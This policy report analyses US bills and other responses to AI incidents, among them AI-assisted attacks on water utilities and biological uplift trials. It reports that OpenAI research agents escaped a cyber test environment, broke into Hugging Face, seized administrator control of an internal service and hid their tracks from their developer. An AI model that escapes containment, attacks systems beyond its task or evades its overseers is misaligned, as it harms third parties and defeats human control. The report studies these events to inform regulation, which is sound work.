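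All four kinds of incident must happen "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The break-in began in ExploitGym, a structured test, and the model that did most of the damage was not on sale. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) pointed out both problems and asked whether the bill would cover such an incident.

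A government lawyer could argue that the attack did not count as red-teaming, because the bill defines red-teaming as done in a controlled environment, and it is hard to call an environment controlled after hundreds of agents have left it. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", and the agents were still trying to pass the test when they attacked Hugging Face, so OpenAI would probably win the argument about testing.

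The requirement that a company offer the system to others is a second obstacle. Nobody outside OpenAI could use the research model. Customers could use GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model involved, but it went on sale only in 2026. If the revenue test applies to each model separately, the bill would not cover GPT-5.6 Sol, because it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The test makes sense only if "such technology" means a company's models taken together. The department could clarify this, because the bill requires it to revise the definitions of covered companies and systems every year. It would have no similar power to change the definition of a covered incident.

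The bill fits the Anthropic case no better. In June, Amazon had found a way around one model's safeguards, but no model had defied anyone or caused the required damage. The department could issue an order only after a covered incident, so officials worried about what the model might do next would still have needed another law.

Lieu said in August that continuing hacks by AI agents made it urgent to pass the bill in 2026 (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *'AI Kill Switch' bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). In November he told Bloomberg Government that Congress could pass it in the lame duck session, between the election and the start of the new Congress on 3 January. As of 26 November the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee. House Democrats elected Lieu as their caucus chair on 18 November, so he will help set the party's agenda if he has to reintroduce the bill in January.

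### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on the same day as Lieu's bill. It is the more ambitious of the two, and it imposes greater duties on larger developers, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
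| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a safety report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Also over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework; register; undergo a yearly audit |
| Very large | Also over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Submit to continuing assessment by a verifier that the government licenses |

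The verifiers would judge whether a developer's safety framework is good enough, a judgment Scott Wisor found missing from the Illinois audits. A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to tell the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours. The secretary could then suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use for up to 45 days on a preliminary finding and 90 days on a final one. Defying an order could cost $10 million per violation per day.

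The secretary could use this power before any incident had occurred, unlike the power in Lieu's bill, but only for a catastrophic risk, meaning a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The bill would also make this procedure the only way for a federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, which would probably stop the Commerce Department from improvising with export law again.

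Most of Trahan and Obernolte's bill predates July. It grew out of their nearly 300-page discussion draft, the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), dated 2 June. IAPP noted at the time that the draft had appeared soon after the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, and that it expanded the Illinois requirement for outside audits. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Charlie Bullock (2026) of the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the mood in Washington changed with Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April.

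Trahan's summary of the finished bill, whose file name gives the date 21 July, already includes the verifiers and the emergency orders. OpenAI admitted responsibility that same day. Supporters gave other reasons for the changes since June. An endorsement reproduced by Capitol Releases credited "substantial engagement and feedback" for narrowing the part that overrides state law. The break-in did help the sponsors promote the bill. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, co-sponsor Erin Houchin, an Indiana Republican, said that an AI system had broken out of its developer's testing environment "just this week". In Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* (2026), Trahan said that the attack might be the first in a series of escalating accidents.

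The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would probably have covered the Hugging Face break-in, although nobody wrote it with that incident in mind. The bill lists "loss of control" of a model as a critical safety incident. It makes no exception for testing and, unlike California's law, does not require anyone to be hurt. A developer would have to report such an incident within 72 hours of having good reason to believe it had happened, and state whether it involved internal use. But the bill doesn't define loss of control, so OpenAI could have argued that its agents had merely exploited a badly sealed test.

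A 72-hour reporting deadline would have added little in the case of the Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI made public within two days of finding its agents attacking OpenAI's own research network. Earlier, on 5 July, OpenAI's responders had discovered that agents had gained administrator control of an internal software service. If that counted as loss of control, a report would have been due by 8 July, the day after OpenAI restarted its cyber tests. The report would have warned officials, but it would not by itself have obliged OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

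A containment rule could fill that gap, because it would bind a developer before its agents got out. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and another of the bill's sponsors, was pushing to add containment language and to hold a committee session in September to amend the bill (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*). This is the clearest attempt to apply the lesson of the break-in in a frontier bill.

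Trahan published an outline of a new version on 19 November, without the full text. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites Politico's report that the new version would expand incident reporting, protect stricter state laws, and add disclosure and audits for AI systems that help to build their successors. The reported changes do not include a containment duty. Obernolte had not agreed to them, and Trahan was considering going ahead without him.

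### Bills written after the break-ins

Two other House members, New Jersey Democrat Josh Gottheimer and New York Republican Mike Lawler, announced the Stop Rogue AI Act in early September and cited the Hugging Face breach as a reason for it. Sabin (2026), in *New bill cracks down on AI agents after Hugging Face breach*, reports that the bill would give the National Institute of Standards and Technology a year to write guidance for organisations that use agents. Under the guidance, they would keep a running inventory of their agents and tamper-proof logs of what the agents do. The guidance would be voluntary for most organisations, but the bill would push companies bidding for federal contracts to follow it.

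This is an application rule, which is an odd response to an incident with no deployer. An inventory of agents at Hugging Face would not have listed OpenAI's. Gottheimer's better argument was that companies need to know who is behind the agents on their networks, since Hugging Face took several days to learn whose agents had attacked it. But a victim can identify an agent only if the developer has marked it, and agents that hide their tracks from their own developer may not carry the mark. The bill's supporters included the security firm Palo Alto Networks, which sells the kind of monitoring the bill would encourage. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator from Virginia, introduced a bill with a similar focus on companies that sell agents. Under his bill, independent bodies created by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) would vet the sellers.

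Gottheimer and Lawler's next bill, the American AI Security Act, would bind developers. They introduced it on 10 November, having announced it in September alongside a separate bill on Chinese open-weight models. MeriTalk reports that developers would have to let the National Security Agency examine a powerful model for 30 days before its release, with a possible 30-day extension. The agency would look for abilities that could help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological or radiological weapons. A developer would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before releasing the model, but could go ahead if the agency missed its deadline.

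The American AI Security Act closely follows Trump's June order but makes the voluntary part compulsory. It therefore came more from the debate over Mythos than from the break-ins. It would not have prevented them, because a review before release comes too late for a model that attacks someone while its developer is still testing it. The bill was with two House committees in November.

In September, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced plans for a permanent ban on building superintelligence. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) quotes their summary, which defines superintelligence as systems that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance and capabilities". That definition could cover systems that developers already hope to build within a few years, which makes the proposal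 much stricter than any other sponsor's.

### The Senate talks

In September, the most likely source of a law was a Senate negotiation among John Thune, the Republican majority leader, Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman of the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. According to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026), they were discussing a law that would let the Commerce Secretary require developers to prove they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (a "duty of care") and send government auditors to test their products. The law might also let the government ask a federal court to block the release of an unsafe model. In return, it would stop states from enforcing their own rules on some of the same risks.

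A duty of care would have suited the Hugging Face break-in better than any definition of an incident, because it applies regardless of where the harm began or whether the model was on sale. OpenAI would have had to explain why it was reasonable to restart its tests after the warnings in May, June and early July. The weakness of such a duty is that it depends on what counts as "reasonable", and Reuters could not find anyone to define the word.

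On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold 2026) reported that senators might introduce a bill the following week. A day later, *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold 2026) described disputes over how far the bill should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election, according to *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold 2026). In November, WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* quoted Cruz hoping that the parties would find common ground on "addressing catastrophic risk" in the next Congress.

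### Liability, a lawsuit and a voluntary accord

Some senators preferred to make developers pay for damage. On 30 September Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, chaired a hearing on rogue agents that Sam Altman had declined to attend. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, quotes him as saying "if you break it, you pay for it." Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor who testified, said that victims may already be able to sue for negligence or over a defective product, but he expected confusing case law and preferred a clearer statute. Criminal law is harder to use because many offences require proof that a person intended the act. Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a developer pays even if it was careful, for agents that cause death, injury or damage to critical infrastructure.

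Strict liability would make even a careful developer responsible, which would settle the question the blame experiments left open. It would also give developers a reason to test more without prescribing how. But it works poorly for a near-miss, since the repairs at Hugging Face were a small expense for a company of OpenAI's size. Liability also cannot deter a developer from risking an accident so large that the developer could never pay for the damage.

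The first lawsuit over the break-in came on 29 September, when an advocacy group, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), sued OpenAI in a California court under the state's law against unauthorised access to computers. LASST did not ask for money. It asked for an order forbidding OpenAI and its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". If LASST wins, OpenAI would be under a court order and other developers would have a precedent to worry about. LASST may first have to show why it can sue over an attack on another organisation.

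On 30 September an official of the FTC, which polices unfair business practices, confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. Axios reported that the investigation had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the break-in, so the break-in may not have prompted it.

A day before the FTC's confirmation, President Trump and six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed an accord at the White House. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a dedicated board committee, the Associated Press reported. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it has no legal force, so a company that broke it would face only embarrassment. Under the FRONTIER Act, by contrast, a developer that skipped an audit could be fined up to $1 million a day.

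### What held up a federal law

The hardest dispute was over pre-emption, or whether a federal law should override state laws. The June draft would have barred states from regulating frontier developers for three years. Bullock called it the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good because it overrode so much state law. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, an advocacy group, said in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* that the draft replaced "a state floor with a federal ceiling". According to Broadband Breakfast, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the ban.

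The FRONTIER Act narrowed this to transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. These are the main subjects of the California, New York and Illinois laws that Trahan's summary lists as the clause's targets. Her November outline would override only state laws that are weaker than the federal one. Democrats such as Lieu want that, but it would deny the industry much of what it hoped to gain. Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, told a panel that the aim was a single "harmonized national approach" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

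Like the drug makers after the Tylenol murders, developers have reason to welcome a national rule if it replaces differing local ones. If a federal AI law lets states go further, developers get new duties and still face different rules in each state. If it overrides state laws, it loses the support of many of the people who most want regulation. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that in July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill.

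Trump was the second obstacle. In mid-September, after Dario Amodei and other company heads called for slower development, he wrote that the idea of AI destroying the world was a "hoax". He also said that existing powers were enough to deal with technology companies, which Reuters took to mean that he would not sign new rules. American officials had meanwhile urged other G20 members to regulate AI lightly. A likely veto makes a bill harder to negotiate, because each side must make concessions for a law that may never take effect.

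Senators at Hawley's hearing also worried about China. Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, said that slowing down could put the United States at a disadvantage, and Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican, said that China would not pause if America did. Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, doubted that China, which controls its internet so tightly, would let AI agents run loose. Gallego was more persuasive about agents that escape, since no government gains from those. The argument about falling behind China also applies to a pause, which might well help Chinese developers, but not to a duty to report a break-in or seal a test environment, which takes very little time.

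Congress then ran out of time to act before the midterm elections. In mid-September the House had one working week left before its break, and Speaker Mike Johnson said that AI legislation could not be rushed. When members returned in November, attention had shifted to a scandal involving Nvidia's chief executive and the company's sales to China, and both parties were trying to add chip export controls to the annual defence bill.

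Democrats won both chambers in the November midterms, with at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. More than half of voters in an NBC exit poll said AI and data centres were a major factor in their vote.

The new majorities make Congress more likely to pass a bill regulating frontier models, but no more likely to override a veto. Most Senate bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need four Republican votes. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers, which would require about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate. Democrats also disagree about who should write the bill. Senator John Hickenlooper of Colorado wants a special committee on AI, while some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own committees' jurisdiction.

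### How much the break-ins changed

| Proposal | Written before OpenAI's admission? | Would it have covered the Hugging Face break-in? | Latest position |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes | Probably not | In a House committee |
| FRONTIER Act | Mostly | Probably, as a loss of control | Trahan is rewriting it |
| Stop Rogue AI Act | No | No, it concerns organisations that use agents | Announced in September |
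| American AI Security Act | No, but it builds on the June order | No, it applies before release | In two House committees |
| Senate proposal | Unclear | Probably, if it includes a duty of care | Stalled in September |

The break-ins did not lead to a binding federal rule, and there is little sign that they sped one up. The two main House bills came out two days after OpenAI's admission, but their sponsors had already written them. Work on the Senate bill seems to have been prompted as much by warnings from inside the industry in September, including an Anthropic researcher's resignation, as by the break-ins, and it stalled. State efforts also predated the break-ins. In 2025, California lawmakers proposed private certifiers for AI developers (SB 813) and a register of AI auditors (AB 1405).

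The incidents had a larger but uneven effect on the content of bills. Agents became a separate subject for legislation, and most of the new provisions applied to companies that use or sell them. The frontier bills changed less. The clearest example is the Kill Switch Act, which its sponsors advertised as the answer to the Hugging Face break-in but introduced with a testing exception that probably excludes that incident. The sponsors may not have had time to redraft it in two days, but they have had four months since then to amend it. Subramanyam's containment language is the most likely to have a lasting effect, if someone puts it into a bill that passes.

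It is too early to conclude that the break-ins won't lead to a law. Congress took eight months to pass a law after the elixir deaths and 21 months after the second 737 MAX crash. The same delays would put a law between March 2027 and April 2028. But those disasters killed people, and the bereaved families kept asking for a law long after newspaper coverage faded. The Hugging Face break-in left no bereaved families, so the pressure would have to come from further incidents. More than two dozen House members joined a new AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November. One of its jobs will be to find out quickly what went wrong in the next incident and tell the rest of Congress.

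## An AI-assisted attack on power, water or fuel supplies

Five days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, attackers disrupted more than 30 water systems in Minnesota. They were deliberately trying to disable a public service, whereas nobody had told OpenAI's agents to attack Hugging Face. A criminal gang or a foreign state could use AI to attack a power grid or a fuel pipeline. Such an attack would frighten many more people than a break-in at a software company, but they could also blame several parties besides the developer.

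### What the British tests show about real utilities

In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Mythos Preview on two simulated targets. One was a company's office network, which an attacker could take over in 32 steps that AISI estimated would take a person 20 hours. The technology news site DIGIT reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 on average. The next best model averaged 16.

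The other target, Cooling Tower, imitated an industrial control system, and Mythos Preview failed to complete it. AISI cautioned that the failure did not necessarily show the model was bad at attacking industrial equipment, because it got stuck on the ordinary computers it had to get through first. A newer version of Mythos solved Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 attempts, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model*.

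Because there were only ten attempts, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7 to 65 percent. But an attacker who doesn't care which town loses its water can try many towns. At a 30 percent success rate, an attacker who tried ten equally weak utilities would have about a 97 percent chance of succeeding at least once. At 7 percent, the chance would still be about even. These figures assume that the attempts are independent and that real utilities are as weak as the simulated one.

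Some utilities are better defended than the systems in AISI's simulations, which had no security staff trying to stop the model. daily.dev's *Claude Mythos Preview completes full cyberattack simulation for the first time* reports the institute's warning that the results apply to weakly defended systems. Small towns can have such systems. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that the country's 152,000 public water systems often lack defences. In SC Media's *Unspecified actors making AI-assisted attacks on critical infrastructure*, John Watters, who runs the security firm iCounter, described a Midwestern utility with one IT worker for everything from email to the treatment plant's controllers.

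A better reason for doubt is that taking over a control system may not stop the water, because staff may be able to run the plant by hand. A simulated plant has no staff to do this. The city of Plymouth switched to manual operation when the July attacks cut communications with two of its water towers and several sewage pumping stations.

### Whether AI was used in Minnesota

The Minnesota attacks happened on 26 and 27 July. The Hacker News' *Coordinated Cyberattack Targets 30+ Minnesota Water Systems as One Plant Goes Offline* (2026) reports that Braham's water plant went offline and the town asked residents to use as little water as possible, while Maple Plain declared a local emergency. Mondaq's *Rising Cyberattacks On U.S. Water Infrastructure* (2026) reports that the plant was offline for only a few hours. Other states had similar attacks, some of which caused flooding or led to notices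 to boil water. CBS News' *At least 12 states report cyberattacks on water systems* cites sources who suspected hackers backed by Iran, which had been at war with the United States since February.

No official seems to have publicly confirmed that the Minnesota attackers used AI. The closest thing to a confirmation was a warning on 19 August from the NSA, America's signals-intelligence agency, and several other agencies that hackers were using AI-generated scripts against Siemens industrial controllers in the United States (NSA, 2026). The announcement described reconnaissance and preparation but did not mention Minnesota, whose officials had not disclosed which equipment the attackers had targeted. *FBI working with private sector and US allies* (Combs, 2026) reported that in September an FBI official, asked about the water attacks, said criminals' use of AI was "happening now". The bureau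 then clarified that he had not been referring directly to those attacks.

The MIRI researchers think the next attack on a vital service will almost certainly involve some AI assistance, and that investigators could detect that assistance fairly easily. They are probably right that AI will be involved, but the Minnesota case gives a reason to doubt that it would be easy to detect, because investigators had trouble identifying even the attackers. The FBI's public notice named no country. Two groups linked to Iran claimed responsibility, but President Trump said he did not believe Iran was involved. Investigators may also have evidence that they cannot disclose during a criminal inquiry, so voters could not react to it.

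People can also wrongly attribute an outage to an attack. After outages hit banks and air travel in November, officials had to tell Congress that maintenance and technical changes had caused them, according to Hindustan Times' *Iran-linked cyberattacks have targeted US energy, water and financial systems*.

### The breach of Mexican government agencies

There is much better evidence of AI use in an attack in Mexico. Between December 2025 and February 2026, an unknown attacker broke into Mexican government organisations, nine by the MIRI researchers' count, and obtained large amounts of private data. Gambit Security later recovered a large collection of material from the operation, and Dragos, a firm that specialises in industrial systems, helped analyse it. Dragos' *AI in the Breach* reports that the attacker used Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT models for core parts of the work.

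One of the attacker's targets in January was the water and drainage utility in Monterrey, according to SecurityWeek. The attacker got into its office computers and tried to reach the systems that control the water, apparently without success. OECD's *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026) lists the case in a public catalogue of AI incidents.

The MIRI researchers describe the breach as an autonomous operation, like the espionage campaign that Anthropic reported in 2025. SecurityWeek calls it AI-assisted, which implies that the attacker did more of the work. Either description is enough to link the breach to AI. Outsiders found the evidence without relying on a developer's announcement, and they could name the models.

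The Monterrey attack had little political effect, probably because nobody lost their water. Illinois may be an exception, because Daniel Didech defended his frontier AI bill there by citing an AI-assisted attack on a municipal water utility. He was probably referring to Monterrey, since the Minnesota attacks came three weeks after the governor signed the bill.

### Who had to follow new rules after Colonial Pipeline

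In May 2021 a ransomware gang locked business computers at Colonial Pipeline, which carries petrol and jet fuel to the south-eastern United States. The gang never touched the pipeline's controls, but the company shut the pipeline down for about five days and paid a $4.4 million ransom. Drivers queued for fuel, and many bought more than they needed.

The Transportation Security Administration was responsible for pipeline security and had relied on voluntary guidelines. Within three weeks of the attack, it ordered pipeline operators to report cyber incidents within 12 hours and to appoint a security coordinator available at all times. A second order in July required specific protections and a recovery plan. Like the FDA after the Tylenol murders, the agency could act quickly because it already had the legal authority.

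Congress took longer. A 2022 law requires operators of vital services to report serious attacks to the federal government, but the regulations needed to implement it were still pending in August 2026. Mondaq expected them in September.

On 12 May 2021, the day Colonial restarted its pipeline, President Biden signed an order telling federal agencies to require better security from the companies that sell them software. His staff had been working on it since the SolarWinds breach, in which Russian hackers hid malicious code in a software company's updates. The order covered only suppliers to the government, and in January 2026 the Trump administration dropped the government-wide requirement that they certify their compliance. Biden's 2023 cybersecurity strategy called for a law making software makers liable for insecure products, but Congress did not pass one. The European Union adopted security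 duties for software makers in 2024, but not in response to a pipeline attack.

SolarWinds is therefore a better precedent than Colonial Pipeline for a rule on developers. The SolarWinds attack came through the supplier's product, so the government put duties on suppliers. Colonial's chief executive told senators that the hackers had got in through an old account protected only by a password, which made the attack look like the pipeline company's failure.

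The Ukrainian grid attacks did more technical damage than the Colonial hack but changed less. In December 2015 hackers broke into three electricity distributors and cut off about 230,000 people for a few hours. A year later an attack briefly disabled a substation outside Kyiv. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers over these and other attacks. Most people outside the security field barely noticed the blackouts. The MIRI researchers take this as a sign that disruption to daily life matters more than technical damage. Distance from the United States probably mattered too, since the Colonial hack left American drivers queuing for fuel.

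| Attack | Disruption | AI use | Where new or proposed duties fell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, 2015 | Power cut for a few hours | None known | Not on software makers |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Fuel shortages | None known | Pipeline operators |
| Monterrey, 2026 | No loss of water reported | Claude and GPT models | None known |
| Minnesota, 2026 | One plant offline for hours, others on manual control | Not confirmed | Water utilities (proposed) |

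The response to the Minnesota water attacks followed the Colonial pattern. Senators Adam Schiff and Amy Klobuchar proposed $300 million a year for water utilities' cyber security. Their bill would also make large utilities assess their cyber risks and extend federal reporting duties to publicly owned systems, according to Farmington Voice's *Lawmakers Push New Funding After Cyberattacks on Water Utilities*. Klobuchar, who represents Minnesota, was also one of the three senators negotiating a law on frontier models in September, but she responded to the attacks with a bill about utilities.

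That bill also faces difficulties. Willson (2026) reports in *'Frightening' cyberattacks on water utilities renew calls for regulations* that Republicans and the industry have long fought security standards for water utilities. According to a security executive quoted in TechRadar's *Is the new Water Cyber Shield Act too little, too late*, the Environmental Protection Agency tried to impose such standards in 2023 but withdrew its rule after water companies and Republican-led states complained about the cost to customers.

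### Other parties to blame

In a real attack on a utility, a foreign government's involvement or the utility's own neglect could draw some of the blame away from the developer. Carro and Lagnado's bank story included neither.

People would find a wartime enemy the easiest culprit to blame. The MIRI researchers expect a major attack to come during a wider crisis, when the public would have little energy left for questions about AI. The FBI official whom Combs quoted described a policy of making hackers afraid, and an order from Trump lets private security companies fight back against them, but neither the policy nor the order places any duty on AI developers.

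A ransomware gang is also easy to blame, and the police can pursue it without a new law. After the Colonial Pipeline attack, the State Department offered up to $10 million for information about the gang's leaders.

People may also blame the utility for its weak defences. The earlier attackers whom American agencies linked to Iran appear to have used devices that still had factory passwords. The public would probably judge a town that ignored federal security warnings much as Nguyen and colleagues' jurors judged the man who had not backed up his files. People may blame the equipment maker too. World Israel News' *Hack of water sector supplier draws FBI scrutiny* (2026) reports that Siemens responded to the August warning by insisting that its products were safe. Trump blamed Minnesota itself, according to The Straits Times' *US warns Siemens devices can be hacked*.

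An attack blamed on a foreign enemy can still lead to rules on an American supplier. Members of Congress who blamed China for the 2025 espionage campaign went on to question Nvidia's chip sales. If Iranian hackers used an American model to shut off a city's water, the developer's opponents would ask why it had let them use the model. The simplest remedy would be to make developers check who their customers are, which would not require them to test or contain the model.

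### The argument that defenders need AI

Anthropic reported in 2025 that hackers had misused Claude, and argued that the abilities they exploited also made it crucial for defence. This is largely true. A model that can find a flaw in a water company's software can help repair it, and a town with one IT worker needs that help more than a bank does. If foreign models keep improving, weakening American ones could leave utilities worse off.

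The government has already taken up this argument. In August the White House announced a six-month pilot in Texas in which Google, Microsoft and other companies would help defend water utilities for free (Infosecurity Magazine, *White House Launches Pilot Program in Texas*, 2026). A wave of attacks thus gave Google, a frontier developer, a chance to appear as a rescuer. Senate appropriators also proposed at least $5 million for AI-enabled security testing and related work at civilian agencies, according to MeriTalk.

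Defenders can use AI to find flaws in their systems, but they still have to fix them. Utilities expect their controllers to last for decades, and many of the devices no longer receive software updates. A better model may help defenders find more flaws that they cannot afford to repair, while an attacker needs only one of them.

The argument is also much stronger against a halt to AI development than against a rule for frontier models. Developers can test a model before release and give trusted defenders early access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. A law requiring both would leave the defensive uses intact. A rule that made every model refuse security work would be harder to justify, as Hugging Face's complaint about guardrails suggests.

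### The MIRI researchers' doubts

The MIRI researchers accept that an attack on critical infrastructure is likely and that people would feel its effects, but they doubt it would change people's minds for long. Attacks may gradually grow more frequent and severe until the public is used to them, and after years of warnings few people would be surprised. AI developers could then turn any remaining anger into demand for AI-powered defences.

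Their case is strongest on gradual change. Most of the July disruptions were short, and the attacks were spread across many small towns. Even a longer outage can pass unnoticed if nobody loses their supply. Press reports in August claimed that Iranian hackers had shut down an unnamed British power plant for several days in July.

There is good reason to be more hopeful, because a law requiring tests of cyber abilities would need much less public anger than the halt the researchers want. The June export controls on Anthropic's models came without any known victims, and officials worried about attacks on the power supply can act before voters become angry with AI companies.

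The researchers acknowledge that defence could fail visibly. If attacks continued after utilities had adopted AI defences, it would be harder to believe that better models would solve the problem. Failure to regulate utilities could also lead to regulation of frontier models. There are tens of thousands of utilities, many too poor to protect themselves, but only a few companies make frontier models. Lawmakers who cannot make every small town secure may decide that it is cheaper to place duties on the companies whose models the attackers use.

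Josh Gottheimer already has a bill, the American AI Security Act, that includes pre-release reviews of powerful models. In a November speech, he called for both those reviews and more help for water systems and hospitals. A major attack could therefore produce both an application rule and a frontier rule, although Trump might veto the frontier rule.

### The attack that would reach developers

Suppose a ransomware gang uses a well-known closed model, which customers can reach only through its developer, to disable a city's electricity company in January. The power stays off for nine days, and 60 people die of cold. Police seize the gang's server and find its conversations with the model, as Gambit found the Mexican attacker's conversations. The developer's records show that its monitoring software flagged the account three times and that a reviewer cleared it each time, accepting the gang's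 claim that it was testing a client's security.

Unlike in Minnesota, nobody could deny that AI was involved, and the developer could not claim ignorance. The long blackout would give journalists and bereaved families time to learn about the ignored warnings before the story faded. With more than 50 deaths, the attack would also meet the FRONTIER Act's definition of a catastrophe. People would still blame the gang, and the electricity company would face new duties, but the electricity regulator could not correct the developer's decision to keep serving the gang.

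The result depends heavily on each of these facts. If the gang had run a downloaded open-weight model on its own machines, no developer would have had conversations to review. If the developer had closed the account at the first warning and told the police, the developer would look more like Johnson & Johnson, and lawmakers would need another cheap safeguard to demand from it. If power had returned after five hours, most news coverage would probably have been about the electricity company's passwords.

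Gottheimer's bill would only partly address such a case. A review before release might have found that the model could attack a power company, but it would not have made the developer act on its own warnings months later. Lawmakers would also need to require developers to investigate and report dangerous accounts, much as Canada's AI minister demanded after the Tumbler Ridge shooting.

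## An AI-assisted biological attack or near-miss

Doctors may need weeks to notice a biological attack, and investigators may never learn that anybody caused it. A plot that police stop early would be much easier to trace than a pandemic, so it could do more to bring about regulation of developers even though it harmed nobody. An attack with a handful of victims would be harder to trace than a foiled plot but easier than a pandemic.

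### How much current models would help an attacker

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether AI helps beginners with sensitive laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience worked alone in a laboratory for eight weeks. Their five tasks together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they worked with is harmless. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 had only the internet.

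Four of the 77 people in the AI group (5.2 percent) and five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6 percent) completed the three central tasks. With so few successes, the AI group's true completion rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the internet group's to 2.6 times as high. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Given how few did, they estimate that the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling in the odds of success.

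An unplanned analysis that pooled all five tasks suggested that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. AI users also tended to get further before they failed, and learned to keep cells alive about six days sooner. But both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

The trial may understate the danger, because developers have since released much stronger models and a determined attacker would practise with them for longer than the participants' four hours of training. It may also overstate the danger, because the researchers supplied the laboratory and materials and simplified some of the tasks. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as an estimate of the worst case. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board but no authority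 over its design.

Developers treat their newest models as able to help beginners, partly as a precaution. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) rates Astra "High" for biological and chemical risk, the level at which a model could meaningfully help a novice create a known threat. OpenAI concluded that Astra did not reach "Critical", the level at which a model could help an expert develop a dangerous new threat or complete the whole process without a person. It said further laboratory studies could change the High rating. Anthropic likewise judged in July that Claude Opus 5 could help with known weapons (a level it calls CB-1) but not with novel ones (CB-2). In June it was less sure about Mythos 5, which it said could significantly help well-resourced attackers if its safeguards were off.

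Outsiders can check little of this. In *Review of the CB risk determination*, independent reviewers agreed that a later model, Mythos 5.1, probably falls short of CB-2. They objected that Anthropic's verdict may depend on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons, and that the company had not reported asking any third party to check it. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, the CB-2 threshold used to concern help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing, but now requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but read literally, the new wording would let a model help an expert team a good deal without crossing the threshold.

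An interrupted or bungled plot is the most likely of the three events. About 19 in 20 of the trial's participants failed at the central tasks, with or without AI, and someone trying to start a pandemic would have to do far more. The trial did not test trained scientists, who would start with the skills that the participants lacked.

### A pandemic that nobody can trace

COVID-19 caused 15 million to 35 million extra deaths, and scientists still disagree about where it came from. In June 2025, a group of experts advising the World Health Organization said that most of the available evidence pointed to animals, but that it could not rule out a laboratory accident because China had not handed over the records it had asked for. In January 2025, the CIA had said with low confidence that a laboratory was the more likely source. Nobody has settled where the 1918 influenza pandemic began either.

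To blame a pandemic on an AI model, investigators would have to show that somebody had made or released the pathogen, find that person, and establish that the person had used a model and that its help had mattered. A pathogen made with a model's help might look no different from one that had evolved naturally or one that a skilled scientist had made alone.

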